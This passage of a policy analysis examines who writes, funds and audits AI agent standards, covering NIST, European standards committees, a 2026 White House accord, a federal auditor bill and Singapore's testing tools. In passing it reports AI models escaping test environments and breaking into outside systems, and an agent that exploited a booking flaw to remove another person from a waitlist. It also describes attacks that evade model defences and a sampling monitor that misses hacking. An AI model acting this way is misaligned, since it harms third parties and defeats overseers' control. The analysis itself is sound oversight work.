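In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. The answers may inform work on evaluation methods as well as technical guidelines, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). More than 930 organisations and individuals had commented by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive comments they found. They link to filings from about 70 organisations. Five of these are based at universities and one, the California Privacy Protection Agency, is a regulator. Most of the others are trade associations or companies, such as Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. These proportions are rough because Wallsten and Lam picked filings they thought noteworthy and left out at least one non-profit that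 commented, the Future of Life Institute.

The companies most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Trade associations wanted the guidance to be voluntary, and one of them, CCIA (2026), warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them much safer.

It's hard to find a shift in any of this. NIST isn't a regulator, and its AI framework was voluntary long before anyone commented. Several of the requests would also help the wholesaler. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others said that an agent needs at least one fixed layer of control outside the language model, such as a program that blocks payments to unapproved suppliers. Some of these companies sell such software. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research centre, was among those that cited evidence for the request, which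 was that some attacks get past a model's own defences more than 90% of the time.

NIST also invited companies to lead. The first aim of its AI Agent Standards Initiative is "industry-led development of agent standards". Accepting that invitation isn't capture, although the government may have made a poor choice in offering it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) presented the invitation to its clients as an opportunity. Much as Büthe and Mattli would have advised, it told them that institutions that engage early may help shape standards before those standards affect procurement and supervision.

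Companies don't seem to be overwhelming federal agencies with research, at least in public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They looked for signs of information capture, in which an industry gains control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match, and found little support for the claim that comments alone work this way. In their model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cites nine or ten. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but that share wasn't reliably different from the share of other groups' comments that cited their own.

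A count of citations can miss the most important part of a comment. A company can describe how its own agents fail without citing anything, and an agency might find that more useful than ten papers. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They cite mixed evidence on whether comments change rules. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while another found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

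Wallsten and Lam think capture by a single company is unlikely for now. The comments came from companies that sell models, identity checks, cloud services, monitoring and much else, and none of them is strong enough to dictate the framework. I find this convincing about individual companies but not about the industry. Vendors that compete over every layer of an agent can still agree that vendors should assess their own products.

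They are more worried about which technical design becomes the standard. For example, if the wholesaler's agent orders a payment, the bank needs to know which agent it is dealing with and what that agent is allowed to do. Okta, GoDaddy and the OpenID Foundation, among others, have their own ideas about how to identify agents, and GoDaddy's relies on internet domain names, which it sells. Everyone else will have to build for the design NIST chooses. Calling the standard voluntary doesn't help much, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require it.

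This could happen without any shift away from the public interest, since the winning design might also be the best one. But the comments are public, so a researcher who wanted to apply Carpenter and Moss's test to American agent standards could at least compare the companies' requests with NIST's drafts and final guidance to see which requests appear there.

### Software and mappings that arrive ready to use

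In the same round of comments, trade groups asked NIST to publish reference implementations, which are working examples of software that meets a standard. These are very useful to a small company that doesn't know where to begin, but they can also replace the standard. Suppose the standard requires vendors to log every action, and the reference software logs every call through a gateway. Developers start to test their products by checking whether their logs match the reference software's. The vendor of a rival agent records all 1,000 of its actions at the database, including 200 that never pass through a gateway. This log is more complete, but it fails the test because its entries have no gateway number. The written requirement hasn't changed, but in practice "action" now means "call through a gateway".

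Whoever writes the reference software gets much of the power that comes with writing the test. Microsoft's toolkit is not official reference software, but it has a program that awards grades, a free licence and a large company behind it, all of which could help it gain that status.

According to a closing note in its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026), the scorecard on which the toolkit has no gaps, Microsoft prepared the document for submission to NIST as part of an "alignment assessment process". NIST's framework doesn't set up a process for assessing products. It isn't clear whether Microsoft sent the document or what NIST did with it. Microsoft also lists a separate mapping that goes through NIST's 2026 request about agents question by question, and it filed a comment on that request.

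A public body with few staff might well welcome a finished mapping. If NIST recommended Microsoft's, the company's view of what counts as evidence would get official weight. Other vendors would presumably copy the format, list their own source files and give themselves full scores because those files exist. The wrong headings and the missing fairness category would remain in the recommended mapping unless someone at NIST checked it.

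Carpenter and Moss's test is unusually easy to apply here because NIST's own text can stand in for the public interest. Microsoft's scorecard departs from that text, often in the toolkit's favour, but nothing suggests that NIST has changed its framework in response. Microsoft's conduct also looks more like careless participation than an attempt to mislead the agency, since it listed eight gaps, printed a disclaimer and made an addition error that lowered its own score.

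OWASP's list of ten risks for agents is a similar case. Several large vendors, including Microsoft, had people on its review board, and security vendors sponsor OWASP's work on AI. Vendors gain from a well-known list of dangers that they can claim their products address. Yet they don't seem to have skewed the list in their favour. It includes items that are awkward for vendors, such as agents that conceal what they do, and it has no pass mark that a vendor could try to lower.

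Microsoft announced its toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list. Its answer to one of them, the hijacking of an agent's goal, was a classifier that is supposed to recognise an agent's intent. But the toolkit misses instructions hidden in a document, one of the main ways to hijack an agent's goal. Outsiders could therefore agree with all of OWASP's list and still get the wrong idea of how safe the toolkit makes an agent. Microsoft also said that it was talking to OWASP's agent security group, the LF AI & Data Foundation and the working groups of CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. Those talks could lead to better tests or to wider use of Microsoft's own.

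The protocols that connect agents to their tools also belong to bodies with paying members. The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to host projects including the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created and many agents use to reach outside databases. Its top-tier founding members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's board controls the budget and decides which new projects to accept, while each protocol's maintainers make the technical decisions. Most of these members sell AI, though Bloomberg is also a large user of it.

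Paying fees gives companies a say in which projects get money, and so some influence over the agenda, but it doesn't buy changes to any rule. The available evidence is mildly reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* says that the institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, belongs to the foundation's working group on agent governance. It adds that many of the points the institute made to NIST had support in such industry groups.

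### The European committee

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has more power than any of these bodies, because authorities will presume that a hiring agent built to its standards meets the AI Act's requirements. It doesn't publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part or whom others described as members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that it found 143:

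| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up the 55% that the organisation emphasises. Four of the people worked for Microsoft, four for IBM, four for Huawei and two for Amazon.

The European Commission gave two accounts of the committee's membership that are hard to reconcile. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent in January 2025, it acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. It also said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the search had missed at least a quarter of them. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman about a questionnaire that the committee's own task group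 had sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Consultants could explain the difference. If the 24 people from consultancies had described themselves as independent, industry's share in Corporate Europe Observatory's count would fall from 55% to 38%. The organisation's sources say that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, and consultants don't have to name their clients publicly. But a consultant has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, so the search may have overcounted consultants. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check whether consultants explain the difference.

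National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join each country's body. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Büthe and Mattli saw an advantage in a national body that presents a single position, but a multinational can help to write that position in several countries. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation has to present the position that its national body has agreed.

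Participants usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, which is harder for a small charity than for a large company. The EU helps by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The trade unions' organisation, ETUC, gets an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, from AI to machinery. If sending one well-prepared expert to meetings cost €60,000 a year (an invented figure), the whole grant would pay for six. The four organisations have no vote, but they do have some influence, since the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

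Companies also hosted or sponsored some of the meetings, though this is a weak reason to suspect them. Microsoft lent its Dublin office for a plenary in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission pointed out that the Irish standards body chose the Dublin venue and that a university hosted the next meeting.

### A dispute over the word "risk"

The most likely case of companies capturing a standard in Europe began with a first draft. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, a standard often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

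The draft in this case was a finished international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. A Microsoft employee had edited it at ISO and was also the European committee's editor for the corresponding item. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the standard.

The problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the firm whose hiring agent turned down 96 of 100 older women puts the chance of a lawsuit at one in five and the cost of losing it at €50,000, and that fixing the agent would cost €40,000. The firm's expected loss is €10,000, so a manager who considers only the organisation's risk would leave the agent alone. Under the Act's definition, the women's lost interviews count as the harm, whether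 or not any of them sues.

This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test than anything in the American examples. The Act sets out what the public interest requires, the proposed text moved away from those requirements, and at least one participant says that companies pushed for the change. But the push failed after other experts on the committee objected, and they agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. There may also have been no bad intent at the start, since ISO had designed a general management standard before the Act existed.

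The companies may still have gained from the argument, because it delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Late standards were one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies delayed the work on purpose. If they did, that would be successful capture, but the evidence is thin. The people who rightly rejected a bad draft also contributed to the delay.

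### What can be said for the vendors

Vendors know things that nobody else on a committee does. For example, the maker of an invoice agent has seen it fail thousands of times, while a professor or an official may have seen only a demonstration. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that private companies are the main users of these standards. It refused to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

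But a company can share that knowledge without writing the standards itself. In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The review was a much smaller job than writing the standards, and it suggests that a public body can know enough to check what industry drafts.

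Vendors also have a good argument that a lenient standard can prevent more harm than a strict one if more vendors adopt it. Suppose a strict standard would prevent 80% of an agent's bad payments but only 10% of vendors would adopt it, while a lenient one would prevent 30% and 60% would adopt it. The strict standard would prevent 8% of all bad payments and the lenient one 18%. The strict one would do better only if more than 22.5% of vendors adopted it. Committees that include vendors are more likely to know whether that many would, though vendors have a reason to exaggerate how many would refuse.

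The argument is stronger in the United States, where companies can ignore NIST, than in Europe, where a provider of a hiring agent has to meet the Act's requirements even if it dislikes the standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that many participants prefer standards "that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". A regulator would have little to enforce in a standard like that.

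The last defence is that open procedures let outsiders correct mistakes. Before CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, they hold a public enquiry, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people and organisations in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to a national standards body. The Commission must then approve the standard before it has legal effect, and governments and the European Parliament can object. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that mistakes can be corrected, but the experts who did so were already on the committee. Anyone who first sees a draft at the public enquiry has missed the stage that Büthe and Mattli thought most important. One non-profit's expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

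Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. In her November 2026 decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open.

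The Commission argues that drafts and minutes should stay confidential because they aren't yet law and publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. That is a plausible reason to protect drafts but a poor reason to hide who the experts work for, since disclosing their employers is unlikely to reduce sales. The committee's code of conduct also asks participants not to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent. As long as that rule stands, neither critics nor companies can show whether companies moved a European standard away from the public interest.

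## The 2026 White House accord and US proposals for outside auditors

In September 2026, six American AI companies agreed in an accord with President Trump to work out safety standards at meetings of their own and promised to hire outside auditors. The European standards bodies, by contrast, have to hold a public enquiry before they adopt a standard. The accord covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, but not the products that other companies build on them. The wholesaler's invoice agent may well run on one of these models, so it matters to the wholesaler who checks them.

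### What the companies signed

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to use the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but no one from Microsoft.

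The accord runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. *An internal checking team.* The team confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
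3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* It assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with the findings.

The line about hacking responds to real incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models got out of their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns well before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Boeing's test pilots and managers discounted warnings in much the same way. The fourth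 layer is a sensible response, because an internal team that reports to directors can bypass an executive who doesn't want to listen.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

| By | What each company should have done |
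|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal checking team, signed a contract with an outside auditor and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convened the board committee to check compliance with the accord |

The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet the deadline for hiring auditors.

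The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, because an auditor who signs in December agrees to a scope and a price a month before the company must have standards for the auditor to apply. Early hiring could help if the auditor points out weaknesses in the company's draft standards. But then the auditor would be helping to design what it later has to judge, as AIUC does when it helps vendors prepare for its own tests.

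### Who writes, hires and reads

Here is how the accord and the December commitments fill the five roles behind a score, with the reader of the report added:

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Author of the standard | Each company for its own controls, and the six together for shared practices |
| Author of the tool | Not specified, so presumably the company or its auditor |
| Assessor | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
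| Payer | The company |
| Overseer of the assessor | Not specified |
| Reader of the report | A committee of the company's own board |

The most important words in the accord may be "operating as intended". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the passages on the second and third layers, and both use that phrase as the test. Since the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor can find that weak controls are operating as intended.

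Suppose a company has its staff read a random 1% of its agents' sessions to look for signs of hacking. In one week, a model tries to break into an outside system in 50 sessions. The chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The auditor confirms that staff read 1% of sessions and reported what they found, and passes the control. To catch at least one such session in 95% of weeks like that, staff would have to read nearly 6% of sessions. An auditor who noticed this could mention it, but would be required to only if the contract included judging whether the controls are good enough.

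The four layers also don't send the auditor's report to a regulator or to customers such as the wholesaler. Independent directors are better readers of the report than the managers whose work it covers, and they can demand changes. But they work for the company and its shareholders, and a chief executive who controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can replace them. In Gujarat, even the old, unreliable pollution audits went to the state regulator.

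### The audit firms' complaint

Two of the most pointed critics of the accord run or work for firms that could get business from it. One is Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved to audit AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves open who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, the evaluator helped design the controls under review. In another, the main risks fall outside the agreed scope. In both, customers could mistake a narrow favourable report for a general endorsement.

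Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Sullivan acknowledges wanting rules for auditors partly to protect those who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them.

Schellman also discloses that it sells the kind of assurance Desai recommends. Desai praises the AICPA's new joint product with AIUC, and Schellman audits for AIUC. Minimum qualifications would keep out incompetent firms, but they could also keep out a university laboratory that knows far more than an accounting firm about how models fail. Desai does accept that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything.

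The complaint is right, even though it comes from an interested party. Credit ratings became too generous when issuers could choose among several honest agencies, and a developer has even more room to seek a generous result when it can choose among audit firms that share no definition of the job. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of quality. These remedies would narrow the choice of auditor but still leave it to the developer, and audit firms have least reason to complain about that control.

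### The case for starting without a law

On the day of the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

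Trump also gave a practical reason, telling reporters that frontier models are very complex and that it is very hard for somebody to come and get into them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This is a fair argument against having officials write detailed rules in a hurry. It also applies to relying on the outside auditors in the third layer, who will have the same difficulty unless the companies give them a lot of access.

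The companies presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said it wasn't the only thing they would ever do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing the development of frontier models, also called it only a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg saw several layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

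Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. If the companies keep to their dates, they will all have auditors about three months after signing. The EU's rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A contract can also change every year, whereas a law that fixed today's methods could force auditors to keep using bad ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

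These arguments support starting quickly and keeping methods flexible, but they don't explain why the companies couldn't have agreed on a one-paragraph definition of "independent". They also depend on the companies keeping their promises, which the administration announced no way to enforce. A company that advertises an audit it never had might face a complaint for deceiving its customers, normally a matter for the Federal Trade Commission. But Duball notes that Trump didn't mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, naming the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA.

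Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and members of Congress had already drafted a more demanding proposal.

### Licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft backed by the Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and the Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, proposes that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that audit AI developers. The center is part of NIST and asked the public how to secure AI agents.

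Within a year of the law's passage, every large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO to audit it twice a year. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The risks at stake are catastrophic ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

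The draft would fill most of the gaps that Desai complains about. The director would write rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report their sources of funding. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff and systems. IVOs would have to describe in their reports any material limits a developer imposed on scope or access. The reports would go to the director, and any state attorney general who had opted in could also see them. The senior auditor would sign a statement that the report omits nothing material. Employees and contractors who report violations would be protected from retaliation, which could have helped Boeing's authorised representatives.

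The director could also order an extra audit to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, a version of the rechecks that worked in Gujarat. But the developer would have to obtain that audit, and the draft does not require a different IVO to do it.

### Who would write the criteria

The director would set minimum requirements for audits. Each applicant for a licence would also submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the director would have to find every element adequate. So the verifiers would write most of the test and a public official would approve it. This is a reasonable compromise while methods are changing quickly, because several IVOs could try different approaches.

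Different IVOs' methods could give different answers to the same question. The draft defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring expected benefits of $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If one IVO's method gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 billion and the developer passes. If another's gives 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the developer fails. A developer that knew both methods would hire the first IVO. The result depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 5%, and nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a few percentage points.

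The draft partly protects against this by requiring the director to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to have acceptable mitigation, or if technology has made its methods obsolete. Losing the licence would end the IVO's business, a harsher penalty than a rating agency faced for a bad AAA rating. But someone has to discover the failure first, and the catastrophes that could reveal one will hopefully be very rare.

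Developers would still pay the IVOs, and there would be few developers. If ten companies qualified and five IVOs got licences, each IVO would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income from this work. Such an IVO would find it hard to show "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry", as the draft requires. The draft would let the director collect fees from large developers, but only to cover the centre's own costs. If the fees could also pay the IVOs, the director could assign an IVO to each developer at a fixed price, which is roughly what the researchers did in Gujarat.

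The draft would also make a licensed IVO almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the job, because a single claim could bankrupt it. But immunity weakens the IVO's incentive to audit carefully, whereas the compulsory insurance that some lawyers propose would strengthen the assessor's.

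Developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or misleading the director in the report they must file after an audit. The draft has no fine for failing the audit, although the director could write rules that require corrective action. Another clause could weaken enforcement because it bars governments from regulating an activity using information that companies gave the centre about it. The centre is supposed to review audit results and refer problems to the attorney general, so a developer's lawyers would surely argue that the two clauses conflict.

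Audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre would publish only periodic summaries that combine the findings, so the wholesaler could not find out how the developer of the model behind its agent had done in its audit.

The proposal is a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, without a bill number. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. The draft was written for the Congress that ends in early January 2027, so if it has not passed by then, its supporters would have to start again in the next one. If it did pass, the audit rules would expire after three years. That would allow about four rounds of audits, with the first due at the end of year one and the others every six months.

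### State bills and laws

State legislatures were considering licensed verifiers before the federal draft appeared. In its original form, California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Applicants would have submitted their own plans for reducing risk, as under the federal draft. The main difference was the incentive, since certification would have been voluntary but would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

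The bill would have given developers more reason to seek a lenient verifier. A developer that needs a report only to comply with the law wants a cheap verifier, but one that can use a certificate in court wants a verifier that is sure to grant it. The bill did not pass in 2025. Several other proposals for state-licensed verifiers share its basic design, and the developer usually pays the verifier.

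The state and city laws passed so far require less or apply more narrowly. California's SB 53, which the governor signed exactly a year before the White House accord, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. New York City's Local Law 144 does require outside audits, but only of hiring software.

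| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who licenses the assessor | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Nobody | The company | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Verifiers, above a federal minimum and with federal approval | A federal director | The developer | Discussion draft |
| California's SB 813, original form | Verifiers, with state approval | The state attorney general | The developer | Did not pass in 2025 |
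| California's SB 53 | The developer, within legal headings | Nobody | The developer, if it uses an evaluator | Law, but no compulsory audit |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The city | Nobody | The employer or vendor | In force, weakly enforced |

The federal draft would block some of these state efforts. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but they could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. Local Law 144 would survive because it covers employers who use hiring software. The draft would probably block a state scheme that certified how a developer trains its models. The ban makes sense if federal audits replace the state ones. On paper, the ban and the federal audits would start and end at the same time. In practice, the ban would begin as soon as the law passed, while the first audit could be a year away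 because the director would need that time to write the rules and license the first IVOs.

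## Tools written by governments, universities and non-profits

The federal draft would let private verifiers write most of the test, with an official to approve it. Other governments, along with some researchers and an industry association, have written tools of their own. This is who stands behind five of them:

| Tool | Author | Who keeps it going | What it produces | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
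| AI Verify | Singapore's government, after consulting companies | A foundation that a state agency owns | A completed checklist and some test results | The company, or an assessor it invites |
| COMPL-AI | Two research institutes and a company | The same three | Scores for language models | Anyone, though the authors publish a ranking |
| Inspect | The UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Results of whatever test the user loads | Anyone |
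| AI Risk Management Toolkit | The British government | The British government | Risk scores from 1 to 25 | The team behind the AI project |
| Valid-AI-ted | The Cloud Security Alliance | The alliance and its members | A score for written answers | The alliance, on answers the provider wrote |

### AI Verify and its voting members

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for telecoms and media, launched AI Verify in May 2022. It consists of a checklist and a program that runs tests. The checklist in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 on safety, 15 on transparency, six on fairness and one on explainability.

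Each check links an outcome to a process and a piece of evidence. For example, one outcome is that users learn about a system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is a copy of the policy. A company could pass with a policy that none of its staff have read. A tool written by a government can thus have the same weakness as AIUC-1, which in places lets vendors document a guardrail instead of building one.

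The program goes beyond paperwork only for older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that sorts loan applications, which it tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. A second program, Project Moonshot, tests language models with questions and simulated attacks. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the first program does not pass or fail systems. This avoids the trouble that Microsoft's green badge causes, but it leaves buyers to decide whether, for example, a model that sorts 82% of loan applications correctly when the data is slightly distorted is good enough. Moonshot does grade its benchmark results, from A to E, so a buyer who sees a B needs to know the grade boundaries.

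IMDA took more care with its mappings than a vendor working alone would. It worked with NIST to match the checklist to NIST's framework, so people who knew each text took part. Microsoft had no such help with its scorecard, which has wrong headings.

In June 2023, IMDA handed the tools to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that it wholly owns. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce and IMDA. Under the foundation's published charter, each has one vote on a committee that guides strategy and the tools' development. IMDA has one vote in nine, and IBM in effect has two because it owns Red Hat. Six members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft could carry a vote at a meeting of six or seven members.

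The companies have less power than this suggests, because the charter gives them no rights over the foundation as a legal entity. IMDA could presumably ignore a vote it disliked. But IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* says that an earlier group of seven premier members would set the strategic direction and the roadmap, so the votes are evidently supposed to count. There is no public evidence that companies have weakened a test. But there would be no public record of a test that was never put on the roadmap, and the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

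### Testing agents in Singapore

In October 2026, IMDA published a starter kit for testing AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it looks at, the decisions it makes along the way, and whether it stays within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

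Checking the steps an agent takes, as well as the result, can reveal problems that the result alone would hide. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that somebody had asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that looked only for a booking could have counted this as a success. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent might pay all 500 test invoices correctly but open the payroll database while processing 60 of them. It would score 100% on payments, but a tester who followed the kit and read the logs would find a breach in 12% of cases.

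The kit is guidance, though, and companies that follow it still design their own tests. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on it, including firms that use or test agents and firms that sell them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation named the first five firms in its scheme to accredit AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation charges them nothing, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, so, unlike AIUC, it has no commercial reason to approve a firm.

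The scheme has two weaknesses. Accreditation in ISO's sense includes impartiality, but the foundation's published criteria cover technical skill, track record, finances and operations, and don't address who pays the tester. Also, Resaro, which sells AI testing, has a vote on the committee of the body that accredited it. Resaro may well deserve its place, and nothing suggests that it got special treatment, but the foundation could easily adopt a rule on such cases.

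Accreditation also covers less than a buyer might assume. It lasts a year and applies only to specific kinds of testing. The foundation warns that a test covers the system at one moment, and excludes risks from differences in deployment and from connections to other companies' systems. Much of the risk from an invoice agent that reads suppliers' documents and instructs a bank comes from those connections.

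Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is a better idea. The foundation tries to match companies that use AI with specialist testers, and plans to pay part of the testers' fees if the testing takes place in Singapore. This loosely resembles Gujarat's reform, where a central pool paid the auditors, but companies volunteer for the sandbox and can keep regulators out of it.

### COMPL-AI: from an article of law to a score

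COMPL-AI starts from a law, the EU AI Act, rather than from general principles as AI Verify does. It tries to turn the Act into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for marking the answers. The Swiss university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. INSAIT (2024) presented it as the first technical interpretation of the Act, with free software for testing language models against the Act.

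The route from law to score is easiest to follow with one requirement:

1. *The law.* Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to cope with errors and inconsistencies.
2. *The principle.* The researchers sort such duties under broad principles, here technical robustness and safety.
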